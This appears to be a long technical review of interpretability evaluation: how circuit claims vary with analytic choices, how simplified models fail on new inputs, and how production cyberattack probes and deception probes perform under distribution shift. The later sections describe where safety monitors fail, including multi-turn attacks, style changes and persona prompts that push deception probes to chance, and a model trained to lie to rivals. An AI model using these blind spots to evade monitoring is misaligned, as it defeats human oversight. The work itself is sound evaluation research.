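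The overall flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that evidence is fit to file only if the most common claim accounts for at least 80% of specifications, or 90% or 95% under stricter standards. No version of the claim passed. The simplest statement for an affected person had only two possible values and still flipped for 39.5% of pairs.

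No single choice explains the disagreement. Holding the metric fixed reduced it most, but partly because the metrics measure different things. For example, sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone, while comprehensiveness measures the damage from removing it. Their results can differ without contradicting each other, as with zero and mean ablation. The 59.4% that remains with the metric fixed is therefore a fairer figure to report than 73.2%.

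### How much of the disagreement is about size

The circuits in Mahale's study ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and these size differences distort several of the results. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 4%, but an overlap this low can partly reflect a difference in size. A 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 10,000-edge circuit by more than 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of its edges. Based on the sizes Mahale reports, about 47% of pairs could not have exceeded 4%, whatever edges they contained.

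Size also affects the comparison with random circuits. Mahale drew random circuits with the same sizes and applied the same rule to them. Over the whole grid, their flip rate was 67.7%, so the discovered circuits appeared less stable than random ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The breakdown shows why:

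| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every attention head and MLP in the model, so the rule always returns the same statement. The discovered circuits also give only one statement at 5,000 and 10,000 edges. These largest circuits account for most of the "early layers, distributed" claims, so the most common claim in the study may reflect the rule more than the model.

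Mahale's strictest test drops size from the claim, keeping only the layers, and compares circuits of equal size. The flip rate was 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold. This figure averages over small and large circuits, which differ greatly. For the version of the claim in the table, the flip rate is about 45% among circuits of up to 2,000 edges and zero among larger ones, so the higher rate is the relevant one for anyone who wants a small, readable circuit.

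### What the study can support

Mahale also tried to rule out that the circuits were interchangeable, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Mahale tested whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits do different things.

That conclusion is too strong. Accuracy rose from 51% to 95% with circuit size, and a third of the circuits in the analysis had only 10 edges. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the other one, 51% is barely above chance. Circuits that barely do the task will agree at random whatever mechanism the full model uses. Among the largest circuits, agreement reached 92% of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a better test of whether circuits are interchangeable, because the circuits it compared recovered at least 80%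 of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest model.

Another problem is that the threshold rule discarded specifications unevenly. It removed 0.3% of those using the comprehensiveness metric and 77.9% of those using sufficiency, so comprehensiveness supplies 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%. Mahale reports this, but a different threshold rule might have produced a different flip rate. Counting the discards as analyses that reached no conclusion would lower agreement further, with the most common claim appearing in about 20% of specifications.

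The rule that turns circuits into claims is also one author's choice. Mahale fixed it in advance and showed that moving the size boundaries changes the flip rate only from 70% to 77%, but this check does not test whether layers and size were the right things to report. Wang and colleagues mainly described what the heads in the IOI circuit do, such as copying a name, and claims of that kind might be more stable. The passage of the Act that Mahale quotes does not mention circuits, and a provider could explain a system's general logic without describing a circuit.

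The study is strong evidence that a single circuit analysis of GPT-2 small cannot support a claim about where the IOI behaviour is located, but it covers only one small model and one task, so it is weak evidence about how often circuit claims fail in general. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Choosing a grid you can afford

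The compute needed for a full grid depends on which choices require a new discovery run. Mahale needed only 1,320 runs for 15,840 specifications, because each run could be scored with four metrics and three thresholds. Researchers should vary choices like these fully, since they require no new runs. Discovery can take a lot of compute. The pipeline that produced the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours.

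A good first pass is to change one choice at a time. With seven choices and three options each, this takes 15 specifications, compared with 2,187 for every possible combination. But it can miss choices that matter only in combination. In Mahale's data, the combination of ablation type and source of corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variance in circuit size (on a log scale), while ablation type alone accounted for 4.4%. Researchers should test every combination of the choices that are likely to interact.

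If the full grid is still too large, a random sample of it is often enough. With 100 specifications that each give a claim, the margin of error on the most common claim's share is about 10 percentage points. A sample that size would have shown that Mahale's 41% was far below 80%, but half the specifications failed, so getting 100 claims would have taken about 200 specifications. Very small samples are risky. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026), a biology study, the share of cells with conflicting results ranged from 0.7% to 20.3% depending on which eight settings were used.

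The same study shows that the variety of settings matters more than their number. Using 24 settings of one algorithm gave conflicting results for 3.8% of cells, compared with 17.3% for 24 settings spread over two algorithms. For a circuit, trying a second discovery method is therefore probably a better use of time than running ten more seeds, which barely affected Mahale's flip rate.

Every option also needs a justification. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on analytic choices made by AI agents, cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's complaint that most multiverse analyses don't justify their alternatives. A grid of poor options can make a sound result look fragile. Options that address different questions belong in separate grids, each with its own flip rate. The report should give the flip rate with each choice fixed in turn, the number of discarded runs for each option, and separate figures for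 each circuit size.

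## Testing an explanation on inputs unlike those it was built from

Repeated discovery runs can produce the same explanation even if it fails on a new kind of input, because most of those runs use prompts from the same templates. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, for instance, was found using sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other something. To test whether an explanation applies more widely, researchers can use it to predict what the model will do on other kinds of input.

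### Predicting before looking

The test has four steps:

1. Fix the explanation, including any thresholds, directions or clusters computed from data.
2. Choose a new kind of input and write down what the explanation implies the model will do.
3. Run the model and count how often the prediction matches its output.
4. Score a simple rival in the same way, such as the guess that the model always answers correctly.

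Writing the prediction down before the test guards against hindsight, as pre-registration does. Comparing the explanation with a rival matters because two systems that are each right 99% of the time on familiar inputs will agree on at least 98% of those inputs, even if they work quite differently.

The score should measure agreement with the model, not accuracy on the task. If the model gets 75% of a new set right and a simplified version of it gets 80%, those accuracies are consistent with the two agreeing on anywhere from 55% to 95% of the inputs.

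Inputs can be new in three main ways, which the IOI task illustrates:

| What is new | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to" | The people, the object and the problem |
| Content | "When Anna and Paul went to the museum, Paul gave a coin to" | The sentence frame and the problem |
| Structure | "When Mary, John and Tom went to the store, John and Tom gave a drink to" | The general rule (choose the name that appears once) |

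Inputs with new structure are often longer or more deeply nested. A claim that a model follows a general rule needs this kind of test, since a method that works only for two names would pass the other two kinds of test.

### Simplified copies of a bracket-matching model

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of small transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}". The training strings used 20 types of bracket and nested them up to 10 deep. The first layer of the trained model appears to work out how many brackets are open at each position, and the second layer uses that depth to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket.

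The team focused on the second layer. Each position there has a query vector and a key vector of 32 numbers each, and attention goes mainly to positions whose keys have a large dot product with the current query. Researchers often simplify such vectors with singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the direction that accounts for the most squared length in a collection of vectors, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Keeping only the first k directions, v₁ to vₖ, gives:

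simplified x = (x · v₁)v₁ + … + (x · vₖ)vₖ

A simplified version of a network can match the original on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. Suppose a network computes two numbers, a and b, and outputs "yes" when a + 3b is positive. On familiar inputs, a is always 10 or −10 and b is always 1 or −1, in every combination. The first SVD direction is a alone, and it accounts for 99% of the squared length. Dropping b changes no outputs on these inputs, because 3b is too small to change the sign of the sum. But on a new input with a = 2 and b = −1, the sum is −1, so the full network outputs "no", while the simplified version uses only a and outputs "yes".

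Researchers usually plot the first few directions and interpret what they see. Friedman and colleagues also put the simplified vectors back into the model so that they could run the simplified model on new strings. They computed the directions from 1,000 training strings. They also tried clustering, which replaces each vector with the centre of its group, and "one-hot" attention, which gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

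| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | How the simplified copies compared |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing, with different bracket types | 100% | An SVD copy with four dimensions made nearly 100% of the same predictions |
| New patterns | Nearly 100% | The same copy often disagreed with the original |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | An SVD copy with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded; the one-hot copy was slightly more accurate than the original |

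Someone relying on the SVD copies would therefore have underestimated how well the model generalises, while someone relying on the one-hot copy would have overestimated it. The overestimate is more dangerous if the aim is to find out where a model will fail. On deep strings, the original model sometimes gave the most attention to the correct bracket but enough to others to produce a wrong answer. One-hot attention removes that interference, so the copy lacks this weakness.

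The SVD copies seem to have kept the model's coarse features and lost its fine ones. One of the strongest directions encoded whether the depth was odd or even, and the copies tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. The model may also use extra directions for depths beyond 10, which SVD would miss when fitted to shallower strings. Friedman and colleagues think fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might reduce some of the gaps. Some could remain, because a feature can matter to the output while accounting for little of the variation, like b in the example.

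### An easy set of familiar inputs

The gap between familiar and new patterns comes partly from how the team built the familiar set. Short patterns recur by chance much more often than long ones, so the strings with familiar patterns were much shorter than typical training strings, and none had more than 30 symbols. The team also included a set of new patterns of similar length for comparison. But when they drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new patterns, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new patterns.

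The four-dimensional copy was already failing on ordinary strings like those the model had trained on, so a held-out sample from the same distribution would have exposed the problem. Before attributing a gap to the new inputs, researchers should check that the familiar set is typical.

The team's second experiment, on computer code, is cleaner in this respect. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. They compared each simplified model with its original on unseen Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java. The largest gap came from simplifying a head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the function. For repeated words, this reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little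 as 61% on the other languages. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

Some changes produced no gap. The code models showed none on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help to identify the right bracket. There was also no gap in one test on SCAN, a dataset of instructions such as "turn thrice" that a model translates into actions. In that test, the model had seen "jump" only as a single command and then had to use it in longer instructions. On longer SCAN sequences, there was a small but consistent gap. Deeper nesting produced a gap in one task but not in another, so it is risky to infer robustness to one kind of change from a test of another.

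All these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps, but they did not test this.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

A model can also get every familiar input right by a rule that fails elsewhere. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. They chose the training strings so that two rules always gave the same answer:

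| String | Equal numbers of each bracket? | Properly nested? | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
|)) | No | No | Training |
|)( | Yes | No | Testing on unfamiliar data |

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar ones, 66 classified every string as valid, as the counting rule implies, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule implies. Another 18 used only the first bracket to decide. They did not use this rule on familiar data, and it would have failed on many training strings. The remaining models were less consistent.

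The team then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings. They looked for heads whose attention separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from positions where they did not. Having such a head predicted the nesting rule in held-out models with an AUROC of 0.85, but a baseline that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and one training setting (weight decay) scored 0.95. The attention heads predicted better than the baseline only when the held-out models had a combination of layer count and weight decay that was absent from the data used to fit the predictors. The baseline then fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the heads still scored 0.73.

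Predicting behaviour from internals is probably harder in large models trained on varied data. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that sets this task for models that solve olympiad mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will still correctly answer most of the changed versions. In early trials on one model with 8 billion parameters, a probe reached 58% and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's figure varied by about 7.5 percentage points across test splits and came from the best-performing layer, so its lead over guessing may be partly due to chance.

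### When an ablation changes nothing

Li and colleagues also tested whether the bracket models needed their attention patterns. They made every head attend equally to all preceding positions, which removes its learned pattern. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The effect on unfamiliar strings was substantial, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A researcher who tested this only on familiar strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered.

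Two types of head predicted the nesting rule about equally well. Ablation made models with the first type follow the rule less often, as expected, but made models with the second type follow it more often. The second type was a sign that a model had learned the rule, even though it interfered with the rule's use. The team found the same pattern with mean ablation and when ablating heads one at a time, so it does not depend on a single choice of intervention.

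Li and colleagues conjecture that backup pathways explain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model normally uses pathway A and falls back on pathway B when A is missing. On familiar inputs, A is right 99% of the time and B 98%. On unfamiliar inputs, A is right 90% of the time and B only 30%. Ablating A then lowers accuracy by one percentage point on familiar inputs and 60 on unfamiliar ones.

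Counting brackets would be an ideal backup of this kind. It gives the right answer on every familiar string, so a model could switch from nesting to counting without losing accuracy on those strings, but it gives the wrong answer on every unfamiliar one. The team did not isolate such a pathway, but backups exist elsewhere, as in the IOI circuit.

An ablation with no effect is weaker evidence that a component is unused if backup components can take over its role. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a component is equally likely to be used or unused, and that ablating an unused component shows no effect 95% of the time. If ablating a used component shows no effect only 5% of the time, a null result raises the probability that the component is unused from 50% to 95%. If backups raise that rate to 60%, the same result raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%.

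Accuracy can hide the effect of an ablation even when no backup component compensates for it. If ablation cuts the logit difference from 4 to 1, the model still gives the right answer, so its accuracy does not change. A researcher with a null result should therefore check a continuous score, repeat the ablation on unfamiliar inputs and, where possible, ablate the suspected backups at the same time.

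These extra checks do not always reveal an effect. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with 79 models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model has to move "does" to the front, not the earlier "doesn't". Attention to the main verb's auxiliary ("does") on familiar sentences again predicted which models would get this right. But when the team ablated the heads responsible for this attention in the 59 models that had them, average performance on unfamiliar sentences changed by less than one percentage point, and every model stayed perfect on familiar ones. The heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, or the models may have backups that work on both kinds of sentence. Li and colleagues regard the mismatch in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general rule.

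### A circuit that held up better than its features

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a five-stage procedure for studying features: state the hypotheses, extract candidate features, test them causally, test their robustness and evaluate them for deployment. Munigety demonstrates it on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. He trained a small SAE on layer 9 using sentences with 16 names, seven places and seven objects, and found features that respond when one particular name is the right answer. To test robustness, he kept the ten most selective features fixed and changed the sentences.

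The first change replaced the places and objects with new ones, such as museums and coins. The second used a new sentence frame, as in the "it was John who handed" example in the table above.

| Measurement | Original sentences | New places and objects | New frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 3.73 | 3.47 | 3.22 |
| Share of the gap recovered by patching head 9 in layer 9 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
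| Average fall in logit difference from ablating a name's feature | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

The results largely held with new places and objects. The feature effect was 24% of the model's logit difference on the original sentences and 23% on the new ones. The effects of single features varied more, and were slightly larger for Jane, Tom and Carol and smaller for Adam and Sid.

In the new frame, the circuit's head 9, which helps copy the answer, had almost the same effect as before, but ablating the features had much less effect. The effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08 for Sid and from 0.78 to 0.18 for Adam, though only from 0.92 to 0.74 for Mary. The features still responded strongly to their names, so they could still serve as detectors, and a researcher who checked only whether they were active would have missed the drop.

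A third test used eight names that the SAE had not seen in training, including Anna, Mark and Lucy. The model got every sentence right, with a logit difference of 3.83, and Munigety reports that the circuit held here too. But none of the ten features was the most active for any new name. Three other features were the most active instead, each for several names. One of them responded most strongly to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. "This feature represents Mary" may fairly describe one feature, but a list of such descriptions does not explain how the model handles names in general.

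Munigety's figures for the original sentences are inconsistent. The average feature effect is 0.89 in the robustness tests but 0.67 in an earlier section, and the effect for Sid is 0.85 in one place and 0.34 in another. These differences are larger than the drop from 0.89 to 0.79, so that drop may be noise. The fall under the new frame is more convincing, although it is 53% when measured from 0.89 and only 37% when measured from 0.67.

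Munigety also argues that the model has redundant pathways, because it still got 98% of sentences right after 15 features were ablated at once. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each feature mainly affects sentences whose answer is the name it corresponds to, so ablating many features does little extra damage to any one sentence. The top ten features cover ten of the 16 names. If each lowers the logit difference by 0.67 on its own sentences and the names are equally common, ablating all ten should lower the overall average by about 0.42. It fell by 0.39, so redundancy isn't needed to explain the result. The model stayed accurate mainly because its logit difference was large to begin with.

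All three tests changed the wording or content of the sentences but kept their structure. They support the claim that head 9 plays a similar role in other sentences with two names, one of them repeated. Sentences with three names, or with an extra clause between the names and the answer, would test whether the explanation holds for other structures.

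## Testing probes under the conditions of use

Companies now run probes on live traffic, so a probe that fails on new inputs can let an attack through, whereas a circuit that fails on new sentences misleads the people studying it. Google, for example, has added probes to Gemini to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. The inputs a probe receives in use often differ from the examples researchers built it on, which is known as distribution shift.

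### Training and scoring a probe

Researchers usually build a probe in four steps:

1. They collect examples with and without the property, run the model on them and store the activations at one layer. This gives a list of numbers, x, for each token.
2. They fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b tends to be high when the property is present and low when it is absent.
3. They combine the token scores into one score for the whole text, for instance by averaging them.
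4. They choose a threshold. The system acts on any text that scores above it, perhaps by blocking the request.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it makes probes easy to compare but does not test the fourth step.

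Researchers often measure AUROC on examples held out from the training dataset. This shows whether the probe has memorised its training examples, but it can't reveal a shortcut that works across the whole dataset. For instance, many deception probes follow a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The model is given a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a deceptive one. The probe is then trained to tell the two cases apart. A probe that detected only traces of the instruction would still have an AUROC of 1 on the held-out pairs.

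### The data for the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a much harder test. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained the probes on some kinds of input, used fewer kinds for validation (choosing the threshold and the best training run), and ran the final test on all kinds.

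| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long ordinary requests | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long inputs containing an attack | No | No | Yes |
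| Attacks disguised to get past safeguards (two sets) | No | No | Yes |

The harmless security questions are included because they resemble attacks. One is how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software vulnerability. A probe that only detected talk of hacking would flag it.

The data differ between sets even in rows marked "Yes" three times. The short ordinary requests in the training set include traffic from one Google product, while those in the validation and test sets include traffic from another. None of the validation requests involve coding and all of the test requests do, so the team can't tune the threshold on the kind of data used in the final test.

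The long ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team made them by adding the contents of related software repositories before or after a short coding request. For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

The simplest probe in the comparison averages the token scores:

score = (1/n) × sum of w · x over all n tokens

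Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. A 40-token message with 20 harmful tokens averages +2, which is above a threshold of zero. If the same 20 tokens appear in an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without them.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem, since the maximum is +5 in both cases. But a maximum gives a long harmless input more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 1,000-token request would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token request 59% of the time.

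The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages:

score = highest value, over all windows of ten tokens, of (sum of a × v) / (sum of a)

Here v is a token's score and a is its learned weight. One stray token usually affects a window average less than it affects a plain maximum, while a harmful sentence can fill the whole window.

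The table compares this probe with three others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to classify each input. An attention probe also learns how much weight to give each token, but it averages over the entire input.

| Test set | Plain average | Attention probe | Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
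| Short ordinary requests | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary requests | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.17% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 7.04% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations | 8.20% | 3.28% | 4.92% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 9.40% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 1.34% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
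| Attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 35.91% | 29.34% | 26.25% | 13.51% |

The plain average looks only somewhat worse than the selected probe on short attacks, but it misses almost all long ones. Its false-alarm rate on long ordinary requests is low only because it hardly ever flags a long input of any kind.

### What architecture and training data each contributed

Either a better architecture or training on long inputs was enough to fix the problem with length. The selected probe missed only 3% of long attacks, although its training set contained no long inputs. Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data cut its misses from 88% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out.

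Neither change solved the problem of attacks spread over several turns. The selected probe still missed 26% of them, and the attention probe with long training data missed 29%, even though the training data for both included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their main comparison supports the claim about architecture better than the claim about data, because it varies the training data only by adding long inputs. It does not show how much the security questions or the multi-turn conversations helped.

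The choice of random seed mattered less than the choice of architecture. The team trained each architecture with 100 seeds and kept the seed that did best on the validation data. This lowered the combined test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical seed. With typical seeds, the best architecture and the plain average differed by 3.9 points.

Some designs based on maxima failed in the opposite way from the plain average. One flagged 1.12% of short ordinary requests and 82.14% of long ones. It also caught every long attack, which is easy for a detector that flags most long inputs. The validation data contained no long inputs, so validation could not have revealed this problem.

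Attacks designed to get past the detectors remained a problem for every method.

The combined test error needs careful reading too. The published totals fit this formula:

combined error = (50F + 2H + 5M) / 57

F is the average false-alarm rate on ordinary requests, H is the average false-alarm rate on harmless security inputs, and M is the average share of attacks missed across the five attack sets. F is weighted heavily because nearly all real traffic is ordinary. For the selected probe, F is about 0.97%, H is 9.1% and M is 16.5%, which gives a combined error of 2.6%. A reader who saw only the combined error could not tell that the probe missed about one attack in six.

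A detector that never flagged anything would have an error of 8.8% by the same formula. The plain average had an error of 6.2%, and an older design that takes the maximum of a running average had an error of 8.6%, barely better than no detector. A paper that reports a combined score should therefore also report the separate error rates and the score of a detector that never flags anything.

### Deception probes and changes of style

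Deception probes usually get less demanding tests. Kumar (2026) notes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that published probes often score above 0.96 on clean data. Kumar trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, using questions that the models answered when told to be honest or to lie. On held-out questions, every probe scored at least 0.998.

Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, Shakespearean or robotic, and applied the same probes. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4B model, 0.609 for the 12B model and 0.485 for the 27B model. The style instructions were not meant to evade the probes, but they reduced the probe on the 27B model to about chance.

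In a second experiment, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probe for the 27B model averaged 0.983 on styles it had not trained on. Kumar concludes that the collapse resulted entirely from narrow training data.

Kumar's figures suggest that something other than varied training contributed more to the improvement. In the second experiment, the probe read layer 34 of the 27B model instead of layer 27. At the new layer, a probe trained without any extra styles averaged 0.921 on the four test styles, compared with 0.485 in the first experiment. Varied training therefore accounts for a gain of 0.062, and whatever else changed between the experiments accounts for 0.436. The 4B model's score also rose, from 0.78 to 0.92, before any extra styles were added. The choice of layer may have mattered more than varied training, but results on clean data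 did not reveal this.

These probes also seem to detect the instruction to deceive rather than lying itself. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probes scored these examples as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both groups in the two models Kumar checked. Detecting the instruction could still be useful for monitoring, but it is different from detecting false answers.

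### Role-play and the effect of model size

A probe can pass one test on new data and fail another, depending on how the new data resemble the training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B with the honest and deceptive instructions described above. Three scored 1.000 on held-out facts.

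The researchers then used two new datasets. In the first, the honest and deceptive versions contain the same answer, and only the scenario in the system prompt determines whether it is a lie. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95. In the second, a set of role-plays, the scenario stays the same and the answer changes. The best probe scored 0.706. The first dataset resembles the training data because the label again depends on the system prompt, so a high score there is weak evidence that a probe can recognise a lie from the answer.

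Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported 0.964 on the same role-play data with Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that using a larger model explains the difference, but they did not test one. They cite McKenzie and colleagues, who trained the same type of probe to detect high-stakes conversations. Those probes scored 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916 on models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, a gain of 0.03, compared with the gap of 0.26 on role-play. Size could matter more for deception, but differences between the two studies' role-play pipelines may explain part of the gap.

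The problem also persists with a 70B model. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier probes on Llama-3.3-70B and two other models. They gave the models 15 personas that reject basic facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing took place on a film set. For each question, they also collected the correct answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant.

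Most probes separated the two kinds of answer well when each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. But the system prompt alone was enough to predict the label. The team therefore put both kinds of answer after the persona's prompt, so that a probe had to use the answer itself.

They also built tests that separate truth from cues that often accompany it. In one, the model is asked to compute 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that tracks whether an answer follows instructions, rather than whether it is true, will rank "[11]" above "(13)".

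| Contrast in the probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters who tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
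| True and false facts, including cases where the instruction demands the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the team's own probe. Its training data include cases in which the true answer goes against the instruction, so its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the personas is better evidence, because its training data included no personas. But the probe may depend on other cues that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all of the team's tests for misleading cues, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

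Whether these scores count as failures depends on what the detector is for. von Klinski and colleagues treat a persona's false statement as a lie because the user receives the same misinformation whatever the reason. A company that hosts interactive fiction would not want such statements treated as lies, since a detector that flagged every villain's lines would be useless to it. Researchers who claim that a probe is robust therefore have to specify which outputs should trigger it.

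### How much depends on the training prompt

The wording of the instructions used in training strongly affects how well these probes perform. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens the probe read. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. When they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

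These percentages depend on the options compared. The team tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of the smaller model, while the instructions ranged from white lies and bluffing to forgery. Testing more layers could have raised the layer's share, and Kumar's results suggest that the choice of layer sometimes matters a great deal. The finding still shows that a paper reporting one pair of instructions has tested very little of what determines its score.

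The standard instructions averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That last figure is probably too high, because the team chose the instructions for each dataset by their score on that same dataset, which inflates the result as picking the best of ten layers does. Natarajan and colleagues present 0.797 as an upper limit. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it, and they report that tests on synthetic data support this approach.

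### Missing information or narrow training data

When a probe fails in a new setting, the activations may no longer contain the information it needs, or the information may still be there but the probe's training data led it to rely on something else. Missing information would be a serious obstacle to monitoring, while better training data might fix the other problem.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how narrow training data can make information seem to vanish. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model has to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

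If the flag is 1, the labels are:

| User | True value | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on these conversations could track either one, and no held-out conversation with an ally can show which. With rivals, the two are always opposites, so the probe's scores add up to one:

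AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

Jayabahu tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been rewarded in training for lying to rivals and lied to them every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the true value when the user was a rival. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

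A score of 0.006 is strong evidence that the information is present, because reversing the probe's output would give 0.994. A score near 0.5, such as the 0.485 for Kumar's largest model, could mean either that the information is missing or that this probe does not detect it.

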